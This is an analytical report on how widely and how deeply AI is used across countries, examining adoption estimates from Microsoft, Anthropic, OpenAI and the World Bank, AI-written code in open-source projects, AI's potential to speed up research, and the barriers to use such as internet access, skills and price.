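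A loop below the threshold can still speed up research considerably. With a gain of 9% per point, the product is about 0.6, so each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large. The total (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ...) levels off at about 2.5 times the first improvement. This is a simplification, but it shows that METR's 1.9-fold acceleration does not require a self-sustaining loop.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if AI only doubles people's productivity, the gain per point is about 4%, which is below even the 7% threshold. Current evidence can't rule out either case.

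Limited computing power and reliance on people could also weaken the loop. One estimate is that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Extra ideas from AI are of little use if no chips are free to test them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

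Improvements that are easy to check may also run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI could cause spurts of progress in some parts of the work while other parts slow the whole process. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in software, games and mathematics than in less self-contained work, so the feedback could increase the lead these fields already have.

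### Uneven skill in one model

A single model can be far better than experts at one task and worse than them at a closely related one. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

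Mythos Preview is much less impressive when nobody has set such a clear goal. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had chosen an unhelpful next step, and asked models to suggest a better one. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

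Whether a task can be checked doesn't explain every difference. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models, including Mythos Preview, beat people on many optimisation problems but have low pass rates on complex debugging, even though a program can usually check whether a bug is gone. This may be because a model gets useful feedback after every small improvement in optimisation, whereas with a difficult bug it gets none until it finds the cause. If it almost never finds the cause, all the attempts in a group fail and the model learns nothing from them.

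AI can also improve quickly at scientific tasks, at least those that an agent can do on a computer and that someone has written a test for. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in September 2026, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5, according to company figures in R&D World.

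## How many people use AI in each country

National figures on AI use are estimates by companies and researchers who can see only part of the traffic. The most quoted is Microsoft's AI user share, the estimated percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 18.8% worldwide, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, and around 10% or less in much of sub-Saharan Africa. All the main measures show much more use in rich countries than in poor ones, but they differ widely on how low use is in the poorest countries. Microsoft's figure for China is probably much too low.

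### From Windows computers to a whole population

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft makes its estimate. The researchers, who work at the company, start with the activity records that Windows computers send back:

1. They take the Windows users in a country with at least 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month. They then work out what share of these people visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot.
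2. Many people refuse to send such records, especially in parts of Europe. Where fewer people than average agree, the researchers mix the country's figure with the global average. If the rate of consent is half the global rate, the two figures get equal weight.
3. They multiply the result by a device factor, which reflects how many computers and tablets there are per working-age person. The factor runs from 0.1 in the country with the fewest devices to 1 at the 90th percentile.
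4. They estimate AI use on phones by assuming that it bears the same relation to AI use on computers as phone web traffic does to computer web traffic.
5. They add the two and subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both.

The last step has the formula

AI user share = D + M − D × M,

where D is the share of working-age people who use AI on a computer and M is the share who use it on a phone. Suppose 40% of a country's tracked Windows users visit an AI tool, the device factor is 0.3, and phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers. D is then 12%, M is 18%, and the AI user share is 27.8%. (These inputs are invented.) Microsoft would have observed only the 40%, and everything after that is conversion.

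Subtracting D × M assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and think it may cause a slight overestimate, but the error could be larger. If everyone in the example who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the total would be 18% instead of 27.8%.

The minimum value on the device scale also raises some estimates. Misra and colleagues set it at 0.1 because they thought the poorest countries would otherwise get unrealistically low results. But if a country at the minimum had three devices for every 100 people, the formula would treat it as having ten, making its estimated AI use on computers more than three times what it would be with the actual number.

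Microsoft's 2026 reports also mention an adjustment for internet access. The published formula has no separate term for it, so access seems to affect the result only through the number of devices and the amount of phone traffic.

### What the estimate leaves out

The 90-minute threshold applies to all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). A person counts as a user after one visit to an AI tool in the whole period, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*. *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), in the trade magazine MediaPost, is therefore wrong to describe the measure as a count of people who use AI daily.

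Microsoft sees only part of the use on Apple devices and lacks consolidated data for Russia, Iran and China, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. It also has too little traffic from many smaller or poorer countries to estimate use in each one separately. The 2025 paper covers 147 economies, but only 111 have their own estimate, and the rest are assigned their region's average.

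Nigeria and Niger have the same figure in the paper, 8.71%, and Ethiopia and Burundi share 6.37%, because these figures are regional averages. Microsoft had no separate estimate for Nigeria or Ethiopia, the two most populous countries in Africa. If the Nigerian government ran a very successful training programme, the regional average would show only part of the effect, and Niger's figure would rise by as much as Nigeria's.

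The world total seems too low. About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so 18.8% of them is about one billion. This figure counts everyone who used AI at least once in three months, so it should be well above a weekly count, but the UN Panel's count of weekly users of conversational AI is higher. The Panel's count includes children and older people and may count someone with two accounts twice, but these differences may not explain all of the shortfall.

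Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) gives a much higher figure, reporting that generative AI has reached about 53% of the world's population. It credits this figure to the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University. The same article gives 64% for the United Arab Emirates, 61% for Singapore and 28.3% for the United States, which match Microsoft's figures for late 2025. Only two countries exceed 50% on Microsoft's measure, so the world average on that measure cannot be 53%, and the higher figure must be based on a different definition of users or of the population.

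### The figures up to mid-2026

The table's figures come from the 2025 paper, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and press accounts of the next report, published on 21 September 2026. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* gives most of the figures in the last column. The ratios are calculated from the rounded percentages.

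| Share of people aged 15 to 64 | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Ratio of North to South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
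| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are still the only countries with AI use above 50%, but Ireland (49.9%), France (49.6%) and Norway (49.4%) are close. South Korea had the largest gain in the latest quarter. The United States stayed in 21st place, as ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports, but its share of users rose by 1.7 points, more than the world average did. MediaPost's headline describes the country as stalling, which is true only of its rank.

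AI use in Latin America is higher in these figures than Bengio and colleagues' rate of below 10% suggests. Microsoft put use at 15.6% in Brazil and 16.7% in Mexico in the first half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, use had reached 20.2% in Brazil and 21.4% in Mexico, and was 25.9% in Colombia, according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*.

AI usage rates below 10% are much more typical of sub-Saharan Africa and some Asian countries, such as Bangladesh (6.5% in 2025) and Cambodia (4.6%). India's rate was 14.2% in 2025, close to the world average.

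### A wider gap and a steady ratio

Microsoft's January report, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide", states that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South during the second half of 2025. This is right in percentage points, since the North gained 1.8 and the South 1.0. But relative to starting levels, adoption grew almost equally in both, by 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South.

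Both statements are true because equal percentage growth adds more percentage points where use is already higher. If use grew by 20% everywhere, the North would rise from 22.9% to 27.5%, a gain of 4.6 points, and the South from 13.1% to 15.7%, a gain of 2.6. The gap would widen by two points, but the ratio would not change. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South in relative terms, by 5.2% against 4.7% in the North, but the gap in points still widened.

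The same arithmetic applies at the top of the rankings. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the Emirates are pulling further ahead of the global average. Their lead did grow in the second quarter, from 52.3 to 54.5 percentage points, but the ratio of their usage rate to the average fell from 3.94 to 3.90.

The gap in percentage points is the better measure of how many people are missing out. The ratio is more useful for judging whether poorer countries are catching up, and a steady ratio means that they are not. Its changes, from 1.75 to 1.79 and then to 1.78, are too small to interpret, given how many assumptions the figures depend on.

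The South's share in mid-2026 was 16.2%, below the North's 22.9% in the first half of 2025. The South will reach 22.9% in about two and a half more years if its share keeps rising by as many percentage points a year as it has recently, or in a little under two years if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

Neither trend can continue indefinitely, because the share of people using AI cannot exceed 100% in any country. When a new technology spreads, the gap in percentage points usually widens while the leading countries grow quickly, then narrows once they have few non-users left. A widening gap at this stage is therefore weak evidence that the divide will last. However, more than 70% of working-age people in the North still do not use AI by this measure, so it is too early to assume that the gap will close by itself.

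About four-fifths of working-age people live in the South, based on the figures for the world, the North and the South. About two-thirds of the world's AI users therefore live there, even though people in the South are less likely to use AI. The labels are approximate, as Forsal.pl notes that Microsoft places the United Arab Emirates and Singapore in the North.

### Counting Claude traffic

Anthropic publishes the AI Usage Index, which measures how much people in each country use Claude:

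AUI = country's share of all Claude use / country's share of the reference working-age population.

An index of 1 means that a country's share of Claude traffic equals its share of the reference population. Australia has 1.6% of Claude traffic and an index of 4.1, so its share of the reference population is 1.6%/4.1, or about 0.39%.

The index's figure of 0.39% is higher than Australia's actual share of the world's population aged 15 to 64. Australia has around 17.5 million people in that age group, which is 0.33% of 5.3 billion. A share of 0.39% implies a reference population of only about 4.5 billion, so the index leaves out roughly 800 million people. Because the published figures are rounded, the number left out could be anywhere from about 600 million to a billion.

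China has nearly a billion people of working age, and Anthropic does not offer Claude there, so China probably accounts for most or all of the missing people. An index of 1 is then an average for the countries Anthropic serves. If the reference population covered the whole world, Australia's index would be about 4.8.

The index is also purely relative, so it can't show whether AI use is growing. If everyone in the world doubled their use of Claude, no country's value would change. A country's value would fall if its use grew by 50% while worldwide use doubled.

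The index also measures traffic rather than the number of people using AI, so heavy users raise it more than occasional ones. Microsoft's figure for Australia in early 2026 was 39.5%, or 2.2 times the world average of 17.8%, while Anthropic's index puts the country at 4.1 times the average. Even if everybody in a country used AI, Microsoft's measure would put it at only 5.6 times the average. A measure of traffic has no such limit, so a few countries with very heavy users can score much higher.

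A country can also rank low simply because its people prefer another AI product. Someone who switches from Claude to ChatGPT lowers their country's index without using AI any less.

### Counting ChatGPT users among people online

The World Bank found that nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. An internet user in a high-income country was therefore about 35 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country.

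This is very hard to reconcile with Microsoft's results. Misra and colleagues also calculated AI users as a share of people online. Among countries with their own estimate, the 15 with the lowest internet access averaged 23%, slightly higher than the 20% average for the rest. For Rwanda, a low-income country, they found 17%, about 25 times the World Bank's figure for low-income countries as a group.

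The two results suggest different policies. Misra and colleagues conclude that lack of internet access is the main obstacle in these countries and that people take up AI readily once they are online. If the World Bank's figures are closer to the truth, most people in the poorest countries who have internet access don't use the best-known AI product, and connecting more people would not by itself add many users.

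Microsoft's estimate is probably too high for the poorest countries. The method assumes that phone users are as interested in AI as computer users, but where few people own a computer, those who do are probably richer and better educated. The minimum device factor raises the estimate further. The paper's full table also contains some implausible results, such as 55% of connected people in Burundi using AI, almost twice the rate in Germany. That figure comes from dividing a regional average by the very small share of Burundians who are online. Misra and colleagues left such countries out of their comparison of 15 countries, but the other two problems remain.

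The World Bank's figures are probably too low. They cover only ChatGPT, so they leave out anyone who uses only Gemini, DeepSeek or the assistant in a messaging app. An earlier World Bank report used web traffic data from the company Semrush. If the 2025 figures do too, they may also miss many people who use ChatGPT through its phone app, especially in countries where people go online mainly by phone.

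Misra and colleagues looked for outside support in Google searches for "ChatGPT", where countries such as Nepal, Pakistan and Peru ranked very high. This confirms that people there are interested in AI, but it does not show how many use it, because Google Trends measures a term's popularity relative to other searches in the same country.

Traffic measures also have a problem in very small countries. The World Bank's ranking put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, and Misra and colleagues suspect that a few heavy users caused this. Microsoft avoids the problem by not separately ranking countries with fewer than two million people.

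### China

All three measures work poorly for China. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its chatbot there, so counts of Claude or ChatGPT use are almost useless for measuring AI use in the country.

Microsoft's figures for AI use in China are inconsistent. The 2025 paper's table gives 15.4%, while its text describes a rise from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular model in January 2025. The table averages data going back to late 2024, before most of that rise, which explains at least part of the difference. But Microsoft's figure for the first quarter of 2026 was only 16.4%. It is much more likely that Microsoft calculated the 20% and the 16.4% in different ways than that AI use in China fell during a year when it rose almost everywhere else.

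Forsal.pl reports that Chinese official statistics put AI use well above Microsoft's figure. The official numbers may be based on a looser definition, but Microsoft's list of tools is clearly incomplete. The version published in 2025 includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao, a widely used chatbot from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ETN reports that Microsoft acknowledges it does not yet count some newer services and expects China's figure in particular to rise when it adds them in its next report.

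China is large enough for this to affect the gap between the Global North and South. Misra and colleagues' estimate of 195 million users, or 20% of the working-age population, implies that China has about 975 million people of working age, almost a quarter of the Global South's total. If the true figure for China in early 2026 were ten points higher, at 26.4%, the South's average would rise from 15.4% to about 17.7%. The gap with the North would then be 9.8 points instead of 12.1, the same as the published gap for the first half of 2025.

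An undercount that stayed the same size would not change the trend in the gap. But Chinese users may have been moving to services that Microsoft did not count, which would make the gap appear to widen more than it did. The correction will also make the next comparison harder to interpret, because the South's share could jump even if no one new started using AI.

### Income and catching up

Richer countries tend to use more AI on every measure. Misra and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between the share of a country's people who use AI and its GDP per person. A value of 1 would mean that countries rank in exactly the same order on both.

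Part of this close fit comes from the method. The device factor can differ tenfold between countries, and it depends on the number of computers per person, which is closely linked to income. Two countries whose Windows users were equally likely to use AI would still get very different results if one was much poorer. People need a device to use AI, so the correlation is real, but it shows little about whether income affects what people do once they have one.

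Income also leaves much of the difference in AI use between countries unexplained. In the 2025 table, Jordan had an AI user share of 25.4% and a GDP per person of about $4,500, while Japan had 16.7% and about $33,800. Kuwait was close to Japan on both. The United States and Denmark had lower shares than their incomes would predict. Misra and colleagues noticed that most rich countries fell between 25% and 45% and suggested there might be a ceiling on use under current conditions. Ireland, France and Norway have since come close to 50%, so any ceiling is higher than it appeared at the time.

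Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per person tend to have 0.7% higher Claude use per person. In this pattern, a country that is twice as rich per person uses Claude about 1.6 times as much per person (2 to the power 0.7), and one that is ten times as rich uses it about five times as much.

The result compares different countries at one time, so it does not predict how Claude use will change when a particular country gets richer. Because 0.7 is less than 1, use rises more slowly than income, so poorer countries on this line use more Claude per dollar of GDP than richer ones. The finding is therefore also consistent with strong demand relative to what people can afford, although people often take it as proof of exclusion.

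The gap in AI use between Germany and India depends heavily on the measure. Germany's GDP per person is about 22 times India's. Anthropic's relationship between GDP per person and Claude use would predict almost nine times as much Claude use per person in Germany, but in Microsoft's 2025 figures, the share of people who use AI is only 1.9 times as high in Germany as in India. Much of the difference is probably in how intensively people use AI and how many pay for it. Many Indians may have tried a free chatbot without using any AI system heavily.

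Anthropic found that Claude use has grown faster in US states that started with little of it, so those states are catching up. It found no such convergence among countries. The steady ratio between North and South in Microsoft's data is consistent with that, although comparing two large groups could hide some countries that are catching up and others that are falling behind.

The result for the states is probably the more reliable of the two. People in Ohio and California can buy the same AI products at the same prices, so a change in Claude's share of use is a fair guide to a change in AI use. The choice of products differs much more between countries, and Claude could lose market share to a local rival in a country where overall AI use was growing quickly.

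Microsoft's data could eventually provide a check on the American result. Its *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* introduced the company's first figures for individual states and counties in 2026. These can show that use is uneven, but Microsoft will need to publish later figures for the same places before anyone can tell whether the differences are shrinking.

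## Where AI is used for programming and research

A country with a larger share of AI users doesn't necessarily use AI more for programming. By Microsoft's measure, the share of AI users in the second half of 2025 was 44.0% in France and 28.3% in the United States. But at the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by American open-source developers, compared with 23–24% in France.

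Data from OpenAI and Anthropic show that people in some poorer countries, including Pakistan, Vietnam and India, use AI for demanding tasks. Much of this use probably comes from small groups of technical users, students and people who can afford a subscription.

### Recognising code that AI wrote

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, measured AI use from the code itself. A revised version, Daniotti (2026), appeared in the journal *Science* in January 2026. Both versions study functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job:

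1. The researchers collected about 4,000 functions that people had written. Some date from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed, and the rest come from later test sets.
2. One language model described each function in English, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. Each human function therefore had an AI counterpart that did the same job.
3. The researchers trained a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell the two kinds apart.
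4. They ran it on functions in GitHub commits and used the locations in developers' profiles to assign the code to countries.

Given one AI-written and one human-written function, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to come from AI about 96% of the time. It still makes mistakes in both directions, so the researchers correct the raw count:

AI share = (d − f) / (t − f),

where d is the share of functions that the classifier flags, t is the share of AI-written functions it flags correctly, and f is the share of human-written functions it flags by mistake. Suppose it flags 35% of a country's functions, with t at 95% and f at 10%. The corrected share is 25/85, or about 29%. (Only the 95% is a published figure.)

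The correction works only if the error rates are similar everywhere. If programmers in one country wrote code more like AI's, and the false positive rate f was 15% there, the same measured share of 35% would mean a true share of 25%. Small differences between countries are therefore weak evidence of differences in AI use. The classifier is also somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real chatbot conversations, which could make the estimates too low.

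| | 2025 preprint | 2026 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 80 million | 31 million |
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |
| United States | 30.1% | 29% |
| Germany | 24.3% | 23–24% |
| France | 23.2% | 23–24% |
| India | 21.6% | 20% |
| Russia | 15.4% | lower than the four above |
| China | 11.7% | lower than the four above |
| Rise in commits at the US level of AI use | 2.4% | 3.6% |

India started late and caught up quickly, and the American lead was shrinking by the end of 2024. China's figure is the least certain, because many Chinese programmers use a different site, Gitee, and because the classifier may miss some code from Chinese models, since the AI examples in its training data all came from OpenAI models. In Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, Wachs says the gap may close quickly because of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's,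 which came out after the period the data cover. The press notice's title is far broader than the finding, which covers open-source Python code by American developers.

The study includes no low-income country, and its data end in December 2024, before coding agents. The shares show how quickly programmers took up autocomplete and chatbots, but they are a poor guide to current use.

### More use by beginners, more output from veterans

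The researchers estimated the effect on output by comparing each American developer's commits across quarters. In the journal version, moving from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. For senior developers, the increase was 6.2%. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced users for 27%.

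Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. If so, a country with many new programmers may gain less from the same amount of AI use. The study cannot confirm this because it measured AI's effect on output only in the United States.

The 3.6% is a tenth of the 36% rise in commits that Demirer and colleagues found among people who adopted autocomplete, a tool from the same period. The 36% may be too high because of when people choose to try new tools. The 3.6% is probably too low because each measurement of a person's AI use in the preprint comes from only eight functions, which makes it very noisy. If AI writes 29% of a developer's functions, chance alone would typically move the measured share by about 16 percentage points. Random errors of this size make a real effect look smaller, and the estimated effect grew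 when Daniotti and colleagues used more functions per measurement.

### GitHub activity in early 2026

GitHub's own counts show that activity on the site has grown since agents arrived. Developers upload commits to the site in batches called *pushes*. According to Microsoft, pushes rose by 78% in a year, from 213 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 380 million in the first quarter of 2026. In Japan they rose by 129%. Developers also created 45% more repositories worldwide.

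Pull requests associated with AI agents increased much faster, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, doubling about every two months. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) also reports a sharp increase from mid-2025 in a collection of 302,600 commits by five AI tools.

The 28-fold rise began from a very low base, when companies were only starting to release autonomous agents. The count also leaves out most other work involving AI. Microsoft describes the items counted as merged pull requests in its text, but its chart label says only "pull requests", which could include proposals that nobody accepted.

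The figures are of little use for comparing countries, because Microsoft gives no national breakdown for agents and reports growth in pushes only for Japan. Microsoft attributes this growth to models that handle Japanese better. This is plausible, since Japan's AI user share also rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. However, South Korea's share rose by 43%, and without South Korea's figure for pushes, it is unclear whether Japan's growth in coding is unusual.

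A push also doesn't show whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. Part of the growth probably comes from there being more programmers. Employment of software developers in the United States rose 8.5% in 2025. Some developers may also have started uploading their work more often, in smaller batches.

Even a perfect count of AI-written commits would not measure how useful they were. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, but undid commits by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. Two countries with the same number of agent commits could therefore get quite different results. Additional code also does not produce an equal increase in finished software, which makes it even harder to use these counts to measure economic gain.

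### How much work people give ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure how deeply people use AI. The company uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. The paper's main measure is *reasoning tokens* per person. These are the tokens a model produces while working through a problem before it answers, and harder questions usually take more of them. OpenAI counted only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, in order to compare people with the same access.

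A heavy user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Heavy users use almost three times as many per message, so they seem both to ask harder questions and to send more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many tokens as the typical subscriber, even without counting Codex, the company's coding agent.

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries with large numbers of ChatGPT users. Subscribers in the leading countries use three times as many reasoning tokens as those in the lagging ones. Subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam use the most on average, ahead of those in many richer countries. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, reports that Vietnam and Pakistan are also among the top users of agent tools.

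Coding varies more between countries than any other kind of task. Users in Singapore, which ranks first, send more than three times as many coding messages as users in a typical country. For tasks such as looking up information, users in the leading countries send only 46% more messages than those in a typical country. These figures cover everyone with an account, so they do not depend on who can afford Plus.

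The reasoning-token ranking does depend on that. OpenAI acknowledges that $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so their subscribers may be unusually intensive users. This effect alone could produce a threefold gap. Imagine two countries, each with 90 people who use one unit of reasoning a day and 10 people who use ten. In the rich country all 100 subscribe, and the average is 1.9 units. In the poor country only the 10 heavy users and 10 of the others subscribe, and the average is 5.5. The poor country would rank far higher, although its people have exactly the same needs and its subscribers use less reasoning in total. (The numbers are invented.)

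Reasoning tokens are also a weak measure of value. A student working through a long set of mathematics exercises may use many more than a shopkeeper whose short question prevents an expensive mistake. The data also exclude the more expensive Pro plan, software that uses OpenAI's models through the API, and all other companies' products. Professional programmers are especially likely to use these, so the ranking may understate depth of use in countries where many programmers have switched from ChatGPT Plus to these alternatives.

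OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The same report offers governments OpenAI's education, training and health programmes as ways to close the gap, and Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the division that sells them. This is no reason to reject the figures, but OpenAI chose the measure and holds the data. The high positions of Pakistan and Vietnam are still good evidence that some people there use AI for demanding work, but poor evidence of how the average user there, who probably has a free account, uses it.

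### What people ask Claude to do

Anthropic classifies a sample of conversations with Claude by task. Coding made up more than half of all use in India and about a third worldwide, according to its September 2025 *Economic Index*. In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of conversations on Claude.ai, down from 40% in March (Anthropic, 2026). The share of conversations about coursework was highest in the poorest countries, and the share for personal use was highest in rich ones.

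Anthropic's explanation is that the first people to use Claude in a poorer country are mostly technical workers and students, and that people with more varied needs join later. India's large software industry may matter just as much. Within the United States, the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use between states. If jobs matter as much between countries, coding will remain a large part of Indian use even after many more Indians start using AI.

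Coding can make up a large share of a country's AI use even if people there do little of it. If coding is half of Claude use in India and a third in Germany, but Germans use Claude almost nine times as much per person, as expected from the two countries' incomes, then Germans do nearly six times as much coding with it per person. For the same reason, Singapore can have the most coding messages per user in OpenAI's data while coding makes up a larger share of use in countries with fewer users.

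People in countries with little Claude use are also more likely to hand over complete tasks, even after Anthropic accounts for differences in the tasks. In countries with more use, people more often learn from Claude or work through several versions with it. More delegation does not by itself show more skill, though OpenAI's report treats delegation as the more advanced way to use AI. A beginner may delegate a whole program because they can't judge its parts.

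### Tasks and pay

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used Anthropic's data to study whose work AI speeds up. They matched each conversation in the data to an occupation, estimated the hours it saved, and ranked nine groups of occupations by pay in each country. Their concentration index is positive when the savings are mostly in better-paid work, with a maximum of 1. In February 2026, it was 0.49 for the United States, 0.78 for Kenya, 0.84 for India and 0.98 for Tanzania. They conclude that nearly all the gains in developing economies occur in a "small professional enclave".

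The formula is

index = (2/μ) × Σ g·e·(R − ½),

where the sum runs over the occupation groups. For each group, g is its share of the hours saved, e is its share of workers, and R is its position on the country's pay ladder, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The scaling factor μ is the sum of g·e.

If one group makes all the savings, the formula reduces to 2 × (R − ½), where R is the group's midpoint on the ladder. American professionals make up 23.2% of workers, and only managers, at 11.7%, rank above them, so the professionals' midpoint is 0.767. If professionals made all the savings, the American index would be 0.53, slightly higher than the actual 0.49. The two are close because professionals account for 84% of the hours saved in the United States as well.

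In a country where professionals are 4% of workers and earn the most, the same pattern, with all use in professional jobs, gives an index of 0.96. Most of the difference in the index between the United States and Tanzania therefore comes from the share of workers who are professionals, and very little from how widely AI use has spread to other workers. The index correctly shows that most Tanzanian workers do jobs in which people rarely use Claude, but it does not show that American use is much more varied.

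Some of the people counted as professionals may be students, especially in the poorest countries, where requests for help with coursework are most common. The method classifies conversations by task, so it counts this help as education work, which is done mainly by teachers.

Anthropic's privacy rules probably exaggerate the pattern further, because Anthropic hides any task that has too few conversations in a country, and small countries lose more tasks this way. The remaining tasks are likely to be common ones such as coding and coursework. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen could follow through three rounds of data, all the remaining conversations were in a single occupation group throughout.

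The index fell in 43 of the 81 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 23 in the previous three months. This may mean AI is spreading to other jobs, but Fan and Nguyen caution that it could also reflect a change in Anthropic's customers.

AI saves an estimated $2.7 trillion worth of work a year across 86 countries. The savings equal 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. The total is based on Claude's own estimates of the hours saved, scaled up from Claude to all AI products. Other reasonable assumptions about that scaling give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

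One example suggests the total is too high. Claude estimates that each conversation about modifying existing software saves 3.24 hours. At American wages, the time saved on this task alone would be worth $293 billion a year worldwide. Daniotti estimates that the United States spends $637 billion to $1,063 billion a year on all coding labour, and that AI's contribution was worth only $23 billion to $38 billion at the end of 2024. AI use grew a great deal in the following year, and the $293 billion covers the whole world, but these differences probably don't explain all of the gap. The contrast between rich and poor countries is more reliable than the total, because the scaling affects every country equally.

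### Researchers

These measures are much less informative about science. GitHub commits don't identify which authors are scientists, and one of the nine occupation groups in the IMF paper combines physicists with programmers, teachers and doctors. Anthropic tracks science tasks worldwide, and their share of Claude use fell between August and November 2025, both on the website and among business customers who use the API. Scientists may still have used Claude more than before if total use grew enough.

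Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy compared researchers across countries in their 2025 study, *ChatGPT is used more for science in countries where it is prohibited*. Daniotti cites this result as evidence that many people get around such restrictions with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. The finding contrasts with the low shares of AI-written code in China and Russia, where OpenAI does not permit access.

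One possible explanation is that scientists and programmers work under different constraints. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that sanctions do little to stop individuals but may have more effect on coding inside firms, where employers may not want staff to use a forbidden service. Language may also matter, because a Chinese or Russian researcher who has to publish in English has a strong reason to use a chatbot even if they never ask it for code.

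## What holds use back: electricity, internet, skills, price and language

To use a chatbot, a person needs electricity, an internet connection, a device and basic skills. They are more likely to use one if it works well in their language, and to use it for demanding work if they can pay for a good version. Microsoft's figures suggest that electricity, internet access and basic skills explain somewhat more than half of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South. These three factors do not explain why most people who have all of them still don't use AI.

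### How many people each condition removes

Microsoft reports the share of the population that meets each condition, along with its estimate of AI use in the first quarter of 2026. The losses in the table are calculated from those shares.

| Out of every 100 people | Global South | Lost at this step | Global North | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 88.9 | 11.1 | 98.1 | 1.9 |
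| Use the internet | 65.7 | 23.2 | 90.1 | 8.0 |
| Have basic digital skills | 48.2 | 17.5 | 70.1 | 20.0 |
| Use AI | 15.4 | 32.8 | 27.5 | 42.6 |

In the South, lack of internet access rules out about twice as many people as lack of electricity. In both the South and the North, the largest drop is between having the skills and using AI. Only 32% of people with the skills use AI in the South, and 39% in the North.

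If the South had the North's electricity, internet access and skills, and 32% of its skilled people still used AI, its AI user share would be about 22%. The gap with the North would shrink from 12.1 percentage points to about 5. If the South instead kept its present conditions but its skilled people became as likely to use AI as those in the North, its share would rise only to about 19%.

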